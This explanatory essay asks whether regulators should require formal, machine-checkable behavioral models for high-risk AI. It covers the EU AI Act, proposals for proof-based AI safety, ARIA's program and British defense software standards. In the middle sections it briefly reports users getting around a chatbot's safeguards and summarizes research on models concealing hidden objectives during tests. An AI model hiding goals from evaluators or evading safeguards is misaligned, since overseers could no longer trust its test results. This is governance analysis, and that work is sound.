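# Should regulators require machine-checkable behavioral models for high-risk learning systems?

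## What a machine-checkable behavioral model is and what AI law asks for now

A behavioral model is a formal description of what a system may, must and must never do, written as states, rules or formulas. It is machine-checkable if its language has an exact meaning, so that software can determine whether the system's design, or a run of the system, complies with the model. Railway engineers routinely use such models, and some researchers want the makers of high-risk AI systems to supply them to regulators.

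High-risk learning systems contain learned components, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. An inspector can read a conventional controller's program line by line, but a trained neural network is a very large table of numbers that reveals little about how the network will respond to a new input. A behavioral model instead describes how the system must behave.

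### Exact rules and other kinds of specification

A specification is the set of requirements against which someone checks a system. A behavioral model is one kind, but most specifications for AI take other forms. Some are prose requirements, such as "the device shall avoid excessive dosing," and two competent assessors can disagree about whether the same event violated one. A test score, such as 98 percent of simulated doses inside a target range, summarizes how the system did on the cases someone chose to test, but does not separate harmless misses from forbidden ones. Model documentation covers purpose, training data, architecture and known weaknesses. It helps a human reader, but no program can check a log of last night's operation against it.

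Behavioral models mainly use two notations, state machines and temporal rules. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them. A temporal rule constrains the order and timing of events, with terms such as "always", "never" and "within ten minutes of".

### A worked example: an insulin controller

Suppose that a company trains a neural network to control an insulin pump. The network receives readings from a glucose sensor and outputs the number of units of insulin to deliver. The company's behavioral model contains two rules, with numbers that are illustrative and have no medical standing: no dose when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and at most 10 units in any 4 hours. Write g(t) for glucose at time t and d(t) for the units that the pump delivers at time t. The rules become:

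- Low-glucose rule: for every t, if d(t) > 0, then g(t) ≥ 70.
- Four-hour limit: for every t, the sum of d(s) over all s with t − 4 h < s ≤ t is at most 10.

The low-glucose rule can also be written as a state machine with two states, "dosing allowed" and "dosing suspended". A reading below 70 moves the machine into the suspended state, a reading of 70 or more moves it back, and any dose in the suspended state is a violation. For the four-hour limit, the machine must also store recent doses and their times.

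Suppose glucose stays well above 70 all afternoon, and the pump delivers 6 units at 13:00 and 5 units at 15:00. The run satisfies the low-glucose rule but breaks the four-hour limit, because the doses between 11:00 and 15:00 add up to 11 units. A short program can detect the violation from the log, and everyone who runs it gets the same answer.

Writing the formula also requires choices that the prose leaves open. If the 5 units had come at exactly 17:00, the formula's window would exclude the 13:00 dose, and the run would comply. With "≤" in place of the first "<", the total would be 11 again and the run would fail. The words "in any 4 hours" allow either reading, and a clinician, not a programmer, should decide which is right.

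A model made only of prohibitions is a poor one, because a pump that never delivers anything satisfies both rules and leaves its wearer untreated. The company therefore needs at least one rule about what the system must do, such as delivering a dose or sounding an alarm within ten minutes if glucose stays above 250 for an hour. The rule must include the alarm because the four-hour limit may forbid the dose.

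The rules in this example check the sensor reading rather than the patient's true glucose, and better rules of this kind would not fix that weakness. One evening the sensor reads 140 while the patient's true glucose is 60. The controller delivers 3 units of insulin, its first dose since noon. A program that checks the log finds a reading above 70 and a total below 10, so the run satisfies the model. The insulin lowers the patient's already low glucose further and harms the patient.

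The checking program worked correctly, but g(t) in the formula stood for the sensor's reading, and the danger depended on the patient's actual blood glucose. Only an assumption connected the two. Engineers use the term "environment assumptions" for whatever a model or proof takes for granted about sensors, hardware, people and surroundings. The company can write this assumption down ("the reading is always within 15 mg/dL of the true value") so that an assessor at least knows what to question, but the pump cannot confirm it without a second source of information about the patient. A regulator who treated the clean log as evidence that the patient was safe would have false assurance, meaning more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence behind its approval supports.

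### Four uses of the same model

A regulator could ask the company to use its rules in four ways, and they differ greatly in cost and in what they establish.

In a declaration, the company files the rules as a document. An assessor learns what the company has committed to, but nobody has yet checked the controller against the rules. In testing, software uses the rules to generate and judge trials. It might feed the controller thousands of generated glucose histories, many with readings near 70 or several meals in one afternoon, and report each violation. Testing can miss violations that would occur only in histories the software didn't try.

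Run-time checking puts a monitor between the controller and the pump. A run-time monitor is software that watches a system in operation and reports or stops actions that break a rule. At 15:00, this monitor would add the proposed 5 units to the earlier 6 and block the dose. On the evening of the faulty reading, the monitor would let the 3 units through because it depends on the same sensor as the controller.

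Formal verification is the strongest check. It is a mathematical proof, usually produced by software, that a design or program meets its specification. Here it would show that no sequence of readings can lead to a forbidden dose. The company could attempt this proof for the network alone or for the network and monitor together. For the two prohibitions, proving the combination is much easier, because the proof can let the network propose any dose and only has to show that the monitor's short, ordinary program passes only compliant doses. Either proof still depends on the environment assumptions.

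A law that required "a behavioral model" without saying what the model is for would not make clear which of these a company must provide, so a declaration would satisfy its wording.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in the European Union

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) calls the EU AI Act one of the most comprehensive regulatory responses to date. The Act subjects some systems, called high-risk, to strict duties because of their use. Before such a system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body shows that it meets legal requirements.

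*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, provided that the product law also requires third-party assessment. The second covers the sensitive applications listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

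Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. Article 43, in the European Commission's online text, prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body, for every listed area except biometrics, including education, employment and law enforcement. Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute "common specifications". Otherwise, a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation.

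Products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which includes the AI requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps medical devices in this group. The insulin controller would therefore belong here if medical-device law requires a third party to assess it. The same regulation moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which also contains vehicles. The Act's own requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. For machinery, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law.

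Jacobs and his co-authors, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue that this borrowing produces a risk classification that fails to properly account for risks specific to AI. If a product law does not require third-party assessment of a device, a learned component inside the device does not become high-risk by the product route, however unpredictable it may be.

### What the assessment has to show

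The substantive requirements are broad, and they largely let the provider choose how to show that it meets them. Article 9, in the European Commission's text, requires a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

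A threshold like this allows some rate of failure. The insulin company might commit to fewer than one low-glucose dose in 10,000 simulated hours and pass with a few violations, whereas a single such dose breaks the rule in its behavioral model. A provider can combine the two, using the rule to define a violation and the threshold to set how many it will accept.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. In the European Commission's text, Annex IV lists many required items, including the system's "general logic", the main design choices and assumptions, the expected output, the metrics, and test reports with dates and signatures. The provider can meet all of these requirements with ordinary prose and tables. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The July amendments extended this option to somewhat larger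 firms.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closest to covering the faulty sensor. It requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. It does not specify how to show that a system is resilient enough. The legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and suggests standards and measurement methods to help address them.

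Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documentation do not count as substantial. A formal behavioral model could precisely describe part of what may and may not change (for example, "whatever the controller learns, it never exceeds 10 units in 4 hours"), but the Act accepts a prose description.

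None of these provisions requires a formal model, and neither do the amendments of July 2026. The amendments do introduce the phrase "machine-readable format" for documents that authorities protecting fundamental rights may request. This means a file that software can open and search, but the file need not contain any rule that software could check a system against.

Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body can still demand further evidence or tests in a particular case, and can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. If all other reasonable means prove insufficient, it can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. An assessor with the right skills might request a check against explicit rules as further evidence. There is no equivalent power to demand evidence where providers assess themselves. The European Commission may update the assessment procedures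 in light of technical progress, so it could in principle add a duty to supply formal models without a wholesale revision of the Act.

Buscemi and colleagues translated the Act's requirements into concrete verification activities and sorted them into two types, organizational controls and empirical tests. For technical robustness and safety they list seven methods: stress testing, drift detection, deliberate fault injection, fail-over architecture, red teaming (attacks by friendly testers), fallback to a human, and calibration of the system's confidence scores. They do not list checking against a behavioral model, though several of the tests would need a criterion for failure, which such a model could supply.

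### Dates and standards in late 2026

The European Union has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, with a later date for products. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of existing systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

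Late standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives products that follow it a presumption of legal conformity once the EU's Official Journal has cited it. According to the European Commission's guidance on standardization, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who must show that a product following the standard does not meet the legal requirements. The Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

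Those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, responded with an exceptional shortcut. If a draft gets a positive result in the public enquiry, it skips the final formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are left for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the program's first product in July: EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

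EN 18286 covers how a company organizes its work, not how a particular system must behave, and it addresses a different part of the Act from Articles 9, 11 and 15. According to the European Parliament note, every other standard was still in development in October. The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. None is devoted to formal specification, although a standard on accuracy or robustness could require it. ISO and IEC already have an international standard on formal methods for neural networks.

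If the duties applied today, a notified body would have to assess a biometric system. The provider could not choose internal control, because neither harmonised standards for the core requirements nor the Commission's substitute specifications are available.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under a different chapter of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendments did not suspend or delay these obligations. Article 55 requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it does not require a formal model of behavior. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for this chapter. It points providers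 to a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

Both sets of rules can apply to general-purpose agents, AI systems that take open-ended instructions and act through tools such as browsers, code and payment systems. The underlying model falls under the general-purpose chapter, and the agent built on it becomes high-risk only if it falls under one of the listed uses or products. Where one company or group supplies both model and agent, the Commission's AI Office now supervises the agent in most cases. If the agent also needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment before release and must delegate it to notified bodies. The European Union's new list of technologies for which such bodies can seek designation includes agents by name, under "emerging AI technologies".

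## The proposals for a mandate and the arguments on each side

EU law does not require behavioral models, so anyone who wants them in conformity assessment has to argue for a new legal duty. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call on governments to bar potentially harmful AI from release until it comes with a mathematical proof of safety. Other researchers develop the mathematics and software that such a duty would need but do not ask for a law. Some of them also criticize the evidence that regulators accept today.

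### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a framework that covers much of this work. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework combines three components to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate.

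The two rules for the insulin controller are a limited safety specification, because they mention only the sensor reading and the dose. With a world model, the company could instead write a rule about the patient that forbids any dose while true glucose is below 70 mg/dL. The world model would have to include a maximum sensor error. If that maximum is 15 mg/dL, the verifier accepts doses at any reading of 85 or more, including the harmful dose at a reading of 140. If it is 80, the verifier rejects every dose at readings below 150, including the harmful one and many that the patient may need. A world model is thus a mathematical statement of the environment assumptions, and someone still has to choose the numbers in it.

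Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want |
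| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: software that searches automatically for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The insulin rules are at level 3 of the specification scale. A program that used them to judge randomly generated glucose histories would be a level 3 verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where the developer at least knows how much the tests leave uncovered.

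Critics may object that nobody can model the world accurately enough. The framework includes that doubt in the guarantee. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound can fall quickly. A pump that acts every five minutes takes 8,640 steps in 30 days, so if ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 42 percent. The paper proposing the framework also concedes that people may be unable to write accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users or the economy.

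They still prefer this route to testing alone. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They argue that developers of systems above some threshold of risk or capability should have to demonstrate safety guarantees. Society could then mandate a level of safety, such as a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of a given size. The paper concentrates on the technical problem, so it offers legislators a principle rather than a draft law.

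### Proof as a condition of release

Tegmark and Omohundro go further, relying mainly on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will satisfy a given specification. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is easy. They cite a verifier for the Metamath proof language that has only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI system can therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people control the specification and the checker. For physical actions, they propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks each action against a formal rule before allowing it. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety.

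They compare the legal duty to drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to prove that its system meets standards society had agreed on, and makers of powerful hardware would have to ensure that their products do not run code without such a proof. Drug makers, however, meet their duty with statistical evidence from clinical trials, so the comparison supports placing the burden on the seller more than it supports requiring mathematical proof.

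The proposal would also change what companies could sell. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that provably safe systems will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Developers would use networks to discover algorithms, then rewrite the algorithms as ordinary code. The insulin company would probably have to replace its trained controller rather than just document it.

Their claim that this is the "only path" to controllable advanced AI rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated somehow, and a powerful hostile AI may find out how. This reasoning is of limited use to a regulator because a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search for one is weak evidence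 of danger. The theorem also applies only to the formal description of a system, and the sensor fault in the insulin example lies outside that description. Their own list of open challenges includes bounding the errors in formal models of physical devices.

### The Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to related work through its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple first directed. The program began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It never depended on a legal duty. The original plan was to show that the most capable AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", software that verifies its output first.

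ARIA has since changed course twice. It first stopped selecting a team to develop specialized machine learning because general models would probably soon have many of the needed abilities, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modeling and proof. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical applications, such as energy grids and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally dangerous model without one.

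Nora Ammann now directs the program, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists rolling funding for cybersecurity as open. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports that the newsletter on guaranteed safe AI made a similar turn toward security. This shift could make proof tools cheaper, but it means fewer demonstrations on the physical systems that many product regulators oversee.

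### An argument that testing cannot verify what governance demands

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that governance texts increasingly presuppose evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or dangerous tendencies, while evaluators mostly observe its outputs. A model that conceals an objective during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it, so clean test results cannot establish that the objective is absent. The paper does not propose proofs as an alternative.

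To show how common the problem is, they compared 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes, a vetoed Californian bill and AI companies' own safety frameworks. For each, they recorded how much model access the accepted evidence requires, from observing outputs to full access to internals and training data. They then judged whether independent evaluators could check the underlying claims with the access that developers granted voluntarily in 2024 and 2025. They rated 16 instruments amber (partly checkable) and three red (checkable only with access that evaluators do not have at scale), and left one unrated. Only Singapore's framework, with its AI Verify testing toolkit, was rated partly green, because its tests cover narrow properties such as measured bias and robustness to specified inputs.

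These ratings are a rough guide. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, and those four did not include the red rating for the EU's conformity assessment. Their rule counts only voluntary access, although a notified body can obtain a model's parameters as a last resort under Annex VII of the AI Act. California's SB-53 gets a red rating even though it accepts test results and company reports, which evaluators can already review. That rating reflects how hard the safety claims are to verify, not a lack of the access on which the law relies. The argument about concealment is stronger and does not depend on the ratings.

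One proposal is for a voluntary remedy. Its supporters want legal texts to acknowledge the limits of testing and developers to let evaluators examine models internally. In the proposed pilot, a developer might claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with a simple classifier that detects such requests from the model's internal activity, an experiment that disables components to see whether refusals drop, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks in advance, and a verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware and publish the result, even if it was a failure. Supporters consider parts of this feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they oppose a mandate for the time being because the methods are immature.

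A behavioral model would not show whether a system has a hidden objective, because it describes only the system's actions. It can, however, forbid the harmful actions that such an objective could lead to, and a run-time monitor can block them whatever the system's objective. Seth and Sankarapu regard such controls as a complement to evidence about a system's internals.

### What a mandate could improve

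Legal duties already work as specifications, but legislators do not write them in a language with exact meaning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, links this imprecision to inconsistent audits. With a formal rule, the provider and the assessor would have to agree before the assessment on what counts as passing, including such details as the exact boundary of the four-hour insulin window.

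With a shared rule and checker, a second assessor could also rerun the first one's work. Brundage (2026) and many co-authors warn that outsiders now lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. The assessor must also know that the input describes the right product. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a blueprint for automated inspection, calls for information that is complete, up to date and attestable, because it may come from sources the inspector does not trust. Ammann likewise argues that a regulator needs good reason to believe that a vendor's proof concerns the system on sale.

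Filings in a common format would make it easier for an authority to compare many firms' stated metrics and risk decisions. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) adapted OSCAL, a US format for cybersecurity compliance, to AI. Their software produces the evidence as a by-product of training, and they tried it on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. The format does not by itself ensure that a file contains a rule about behavior, so its benefits are mostly those of a declaration.

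Formal rules can also reveal contradictions before anyone builds the product. Suppose the insulin company had forgotten the alarm and written that the pump must deliver a dose within ten minutes once glucose has stayed above 250 for an hour. A solver, software that searches for cases that satisfy or break a set of formulas, could find a conflict that a reader of the prose requirements might easily miss. If the pump delivers 10 units at 12:00 and glucose is above 250 from 13:00 to 14:00, the pump must deliver another dose by 14:10, but the four-hour limit forbids any dose before 16:00. No controller, trained or hand-written, could obey both rules in that case.

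### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate guarantees, concede that strong ones impose "a very high burden" even for relatively simple properties of software, because they require highly specialized labor. They reply that developers could spread the cost over many systems once good specifications and methods exist, and that AI could do much of the work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist's account of working with a fleet of AI agents, reports that machine checking has become essential to productivity instead of an overhead. It cites a 91,000-line verified library on prime gaps as one sign of what AI can now produce, but does not claim that other researchers would get the same results. AI has clearly made proofs much easier to produce, but it helps less with deciding what to prove. A mathematician often starts from an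 agreed statement, whereas the insulin company must first work out what would keep a patient safe.

A law that names one modeling language risks locking firms into it. ARIA avoided naming one in its own program. Ammann warns that hard-coding any single language would limit the possible applications, because engineers use different ones for software, random events and continuous physical processes. A law could instead accept any modeling language that has an exact meaning and a publicly available checker. Filings would then be harder to compare unless firms could translate them into a common form, which ARIA's theory teams are trying to make possible. Rules could also become outdated. A law could address this by making approval expire, much as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

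A mandate might also favor large firms, which can more easily afford specialists and can lobby over the content of the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that corporations have become increasingly successful at bending regulators to their interests. The usual reply is to offer open-source tools, and ARIA makes its toolkit open source or permissively licensed by default, but the toolkit is still in development and free software does not replace expertise. Ready-made rules from a standards body would probably help small firms more directly, since a pump maker could fill in the limits for its product without writing its own formulas.

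The most serious objection is that the worst harms may fall outside any rule that people can write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking it once a system optimizes for that substitute. Translating ordinary language into formal rules adds another source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong, which risks false assurance. *SoK* points out that formal checks also cannot show that a company has met its organizational duties.

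Advocates can reply that a rule does not have to cover every harm to be useful. A DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens removes one danger, whatever else it does. Engineers can also write rules for a whole system when they cannot write them for its parts. For example, they can define a collision even though nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in a camera image. This reply works well for a pump or a vehicle but is much weaker for an open-ended assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as tasks become more general.

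With a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, an assessor could see which dangers the proof covers and ask for other evidence about the rest. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence among several, including expert judgment.

### Possible mandates by use and author

A law could require only that a behavioral model be declared, or it could require that the system be tested against the model, checked against it at run time, or proved to satisfy it. The provider, a standards body or the regulator could write the model, which makes twelve basic mandates. The objections apply more strongly to some of these than to others. A declaration costs little but establishes little, and proof costs the most.

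Who writes the rules matters as much. A provider knows its product but may write rules too loose for the product to break. For example, a limit of 1,000 insulin units in any 4 hours would be machine-checkable but far too high to protect patients. A standards body could make rules comparable across firms, but Europe's standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for AI standards. A regulator has the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it usually knows less about the product than the provider does. It could start with guidance. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) recommends that regulators publish machine-checkable examples.

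The work can also be divided. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification, separates setting a public limit on the acceptable failure rate from testing the system against that limit. The named proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Use | Who would write the requirements | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Proof, with run-time checks by hardware | Society, through common standards | Yes, before release |
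| Dalrymple and colleagues | Proof or a sound limit on risk, with run-time monitoring | Ideally the public for acceptable risk; developers state their assumptions | Burden of proof on developers above a threshold |
| ARIA | Proof and run-time checking | People working with AI tools | None proposed |
| *Bounding the Black Box* | Testing | A public decision on the failure rate | Fits existing duties |
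| Cilla Ugarte and colleagues | Declaration | Provider, in a common format | Fits existing duties |
| *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | Proof as optional evidence | Provider | None proposed |
| Seth and Sankarapu | None of the four; evidence from inside the model | Independent body sets the pass marks | Voluntary |

A middle course would be for a standards body to draft the rules, the provider to add limits for its product, and an assessor to use both to test the system or inspect its run-time monitor. None of these proposals calls for such a mandate, which would avoid the need to prove anything about the network itself.

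## Earlier mandates in defense, computer security and nuclear power

Governments have required formal models of software in British defense equipment, American security products and the emergency systems of nuclear reactors. These cases are rough natural experiments because the rules differed in what they required, of whom, and at what stage of development. However, several things differed at once, and people who favor or sell formal methods wrote much of the record. All of the software was hand-written rather than learned.

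### Compulsory proof in British defense software

In April 1989 a British defense minister told Parliament that no adequate standard existed for safety-related software in defense equipment, so the government had to write one (Hansard, 1989). According to another parliamentary answer that month, a consultation would decide how far the standard would make formal methods compulsory (Hansard, 1989). Formal methods are mathematically exact ways of specifying software and reasoning about it, including formal verification.

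The following month, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) published its draft, Defence Standard 00-55, which required suppliers to formally specify and verify all safety-critical software. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) reports that several defense companies tried to persuade the MOD to withdraw it. Suppliers argued that existing technology could not deliver that much formality. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, a history from the period, describes the standard as an outlet for the whole field's hopes and fears, largely because it made formal methods so central.

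Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalls a launch event where one industry representative after another said that the standard "wouldn't work, couldn't be made to work and shouldn't even be tried". By Amey's account, they suggested no other way to improve software. Amey attributes their opposition to managers taking advice from in-house experts whose status depended on the old methods. Amey worked for Praxis, a software company specializing in formal methods that Thomas had co-founded, so neither is a neutral witness. The companies' own cost estimates would be better evidence of whether their objection was reasonable.

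The Ministry of Defence issued 00-55 as an interim standard in 1991 despite the opposition. Its requirements, set out in *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1* (1991), also covered development tools whose failure could be dangerous. The standard did not cover the safety of the whole system, so a supplier could comply fully and still rely on a faulty sensor. A full version replaced the interim one in 1997 and kept the requirement for formal methods.

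### What the first completed project found

The MOD made the interim standard mandatory for SHOLIS, the Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System. A ship's crew uses SHOLIS to check whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with stored limits for the type of helicopter and the maneuver, and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. An error could lead to the loss of an aircraft, so the critical parts of the software had to reach safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the strictest of four grades of dependability.

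*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes how Praxis wrote the software. The engineers turned more than 4,000 requirements in English into a specification of about 300 pages that combined English with Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. They then wrote the program in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language that leaves out features that are hard to reason about.

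Some proofs concerned the specification alone. For example, the engineers proved that readings outside the limits always produce a warning and that readings inside them never do. They also checked that each operation had a defined result in every situation where the crew could use it. Other proofs connected the specification to the code. Software tools generated proof obligations, which are formulas that must all be true if the code is correct, and the engineers had to prove each one.

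The team wrote about 150 specification proofs, which filled 500 pages, and dealt with about 9,000 proof obligations for the code. About 3,100 of these obligations concerned the system's functions and safety, and the other 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as division by zero. An automatic tool proved 6,800 of the 9,000, and the engineers proved nearly all of the rest with an interactive tool. They used informal arguments for a few that depended on hardware without a formal description or that repeated earlier proofs.

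The project took 19 person-years, and proof took about 7 percent of that. The 7 percent excludes the Z specification, which Praxis would have written anyway. The program contained 27,000 lines of Ada, and the engineers added 74,000 lines of annotations for the analysis tools. They spread many of these annotations over extra lines to make them easier to maintain.

Praxis recorded 330 faults and the phase of work that found each one. Specification proof found the most faults per day of effort, followed by tests of the complete system. Code proof found more per day than unit testing, which tests small pieces of a program separately, even though much of the unit testing was done first. Specification proof had the advantage of coming first, when there were more faults left to find. King and colleagues did not compare how serious the faults were, and three of the four worked for Praxis.

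One comparison partly avoids the problem of order. While some engineers were proving properties of the specification, an independent team studied it to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. The test writers' main job was to prepare tests rather than look for faults, but they were reading the specification closely.

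Many of the faults were contradictions. Proofs about when operations could be used exposed 11 operations with conflicting requirements, like the insulin pump that was required to deliver a dose that its four-hour limit forbade. In six other cases the specification was consistent but described the wrong behavior, which the proof itself could not reveal. An engineer noticed these errors because writing a proof required understanding the text exactly.

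Testing found faults that proof missed. Unit and integration tests exposed errors in two small but critical calculations, which proof had missed because the SPARK tools could not reason precisely about rounding. System tests found mistakes in the original requirements and in their translation into Z. Proof can miss such mistakes because a program that matches a mistaken specification still passes. Amey adds that acceptance tests exposed problems outside the formal model. For example, the system had to keep working while someone removed and replaced its circuit boards, a requirement that Z cannot express.

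According to Amey, nobody reported an error in SHOLIS during sea trials and initial deployment. The project refutes the claim that suppliers could not meet the standard, at least for a system of this kind. King and colleagues attribute part of the success to the simple design, with one program on one processor, and doubt they could have achieved as much with a heavily distributed system.

The customer did not inspect any of the proofs. A separate Praxis team reviewed a sample of the specification proofs and found only typographical errors. The mandate therefore made the supplier produce strong evidence but did not ensure that the buyer checked it.

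### From required methods to required goals

The MOD declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 (Jolliffe, 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*). Engineers could still use the 1997 text, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (Ministry of Defence, 1997), to maintain equipment already in service. For new equipment, the MOD relied on a revision of a companion standard, 00-56, which no longer prescribed methods and required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. Hamilton (2005) says in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that this gave suppliers more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf components. A supplier that buys such a component often lacks the design records needed to prove anything about it.

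Civil regulators were moving in the same direction. A prescriptive rule might require a one-meter rail at the edge of a cliff, whereas a goal-based rule would require that people be prevented from falling over it. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), who worked for the UK Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard, use this example in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. They argue that prescriptive rules record past practice, so they suit innovative industries badly and can eventually stop firms from using better methods. They add that a firm that has carried out every required step has met its legal duty, so the regulator gets the blame if the steps were insufficient.

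The argument about responsibility also applies to behavioral models. If the insulin company followed every rule in an approved model and a patient was still harmed, the company could blame whoever approved the model for leaving out a rule. A law could reduce this risk by making the model one part of a safety case and holding the company responsible for the whole case.

Goal-based regulation makes the assessor's job harder. Under the draft rules for air traffic software that Penny and colleagues describe, a provider must show that its safety requirements are right, that the software meets them, that it can trace each requirement into the finished product, and that all the evidence concerns the version it will use. The rules grade the required evidence from 1 to 5 and call for a second, independent argument at the higher grades, but the regulator still has to judge whether each argument is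 convincing.

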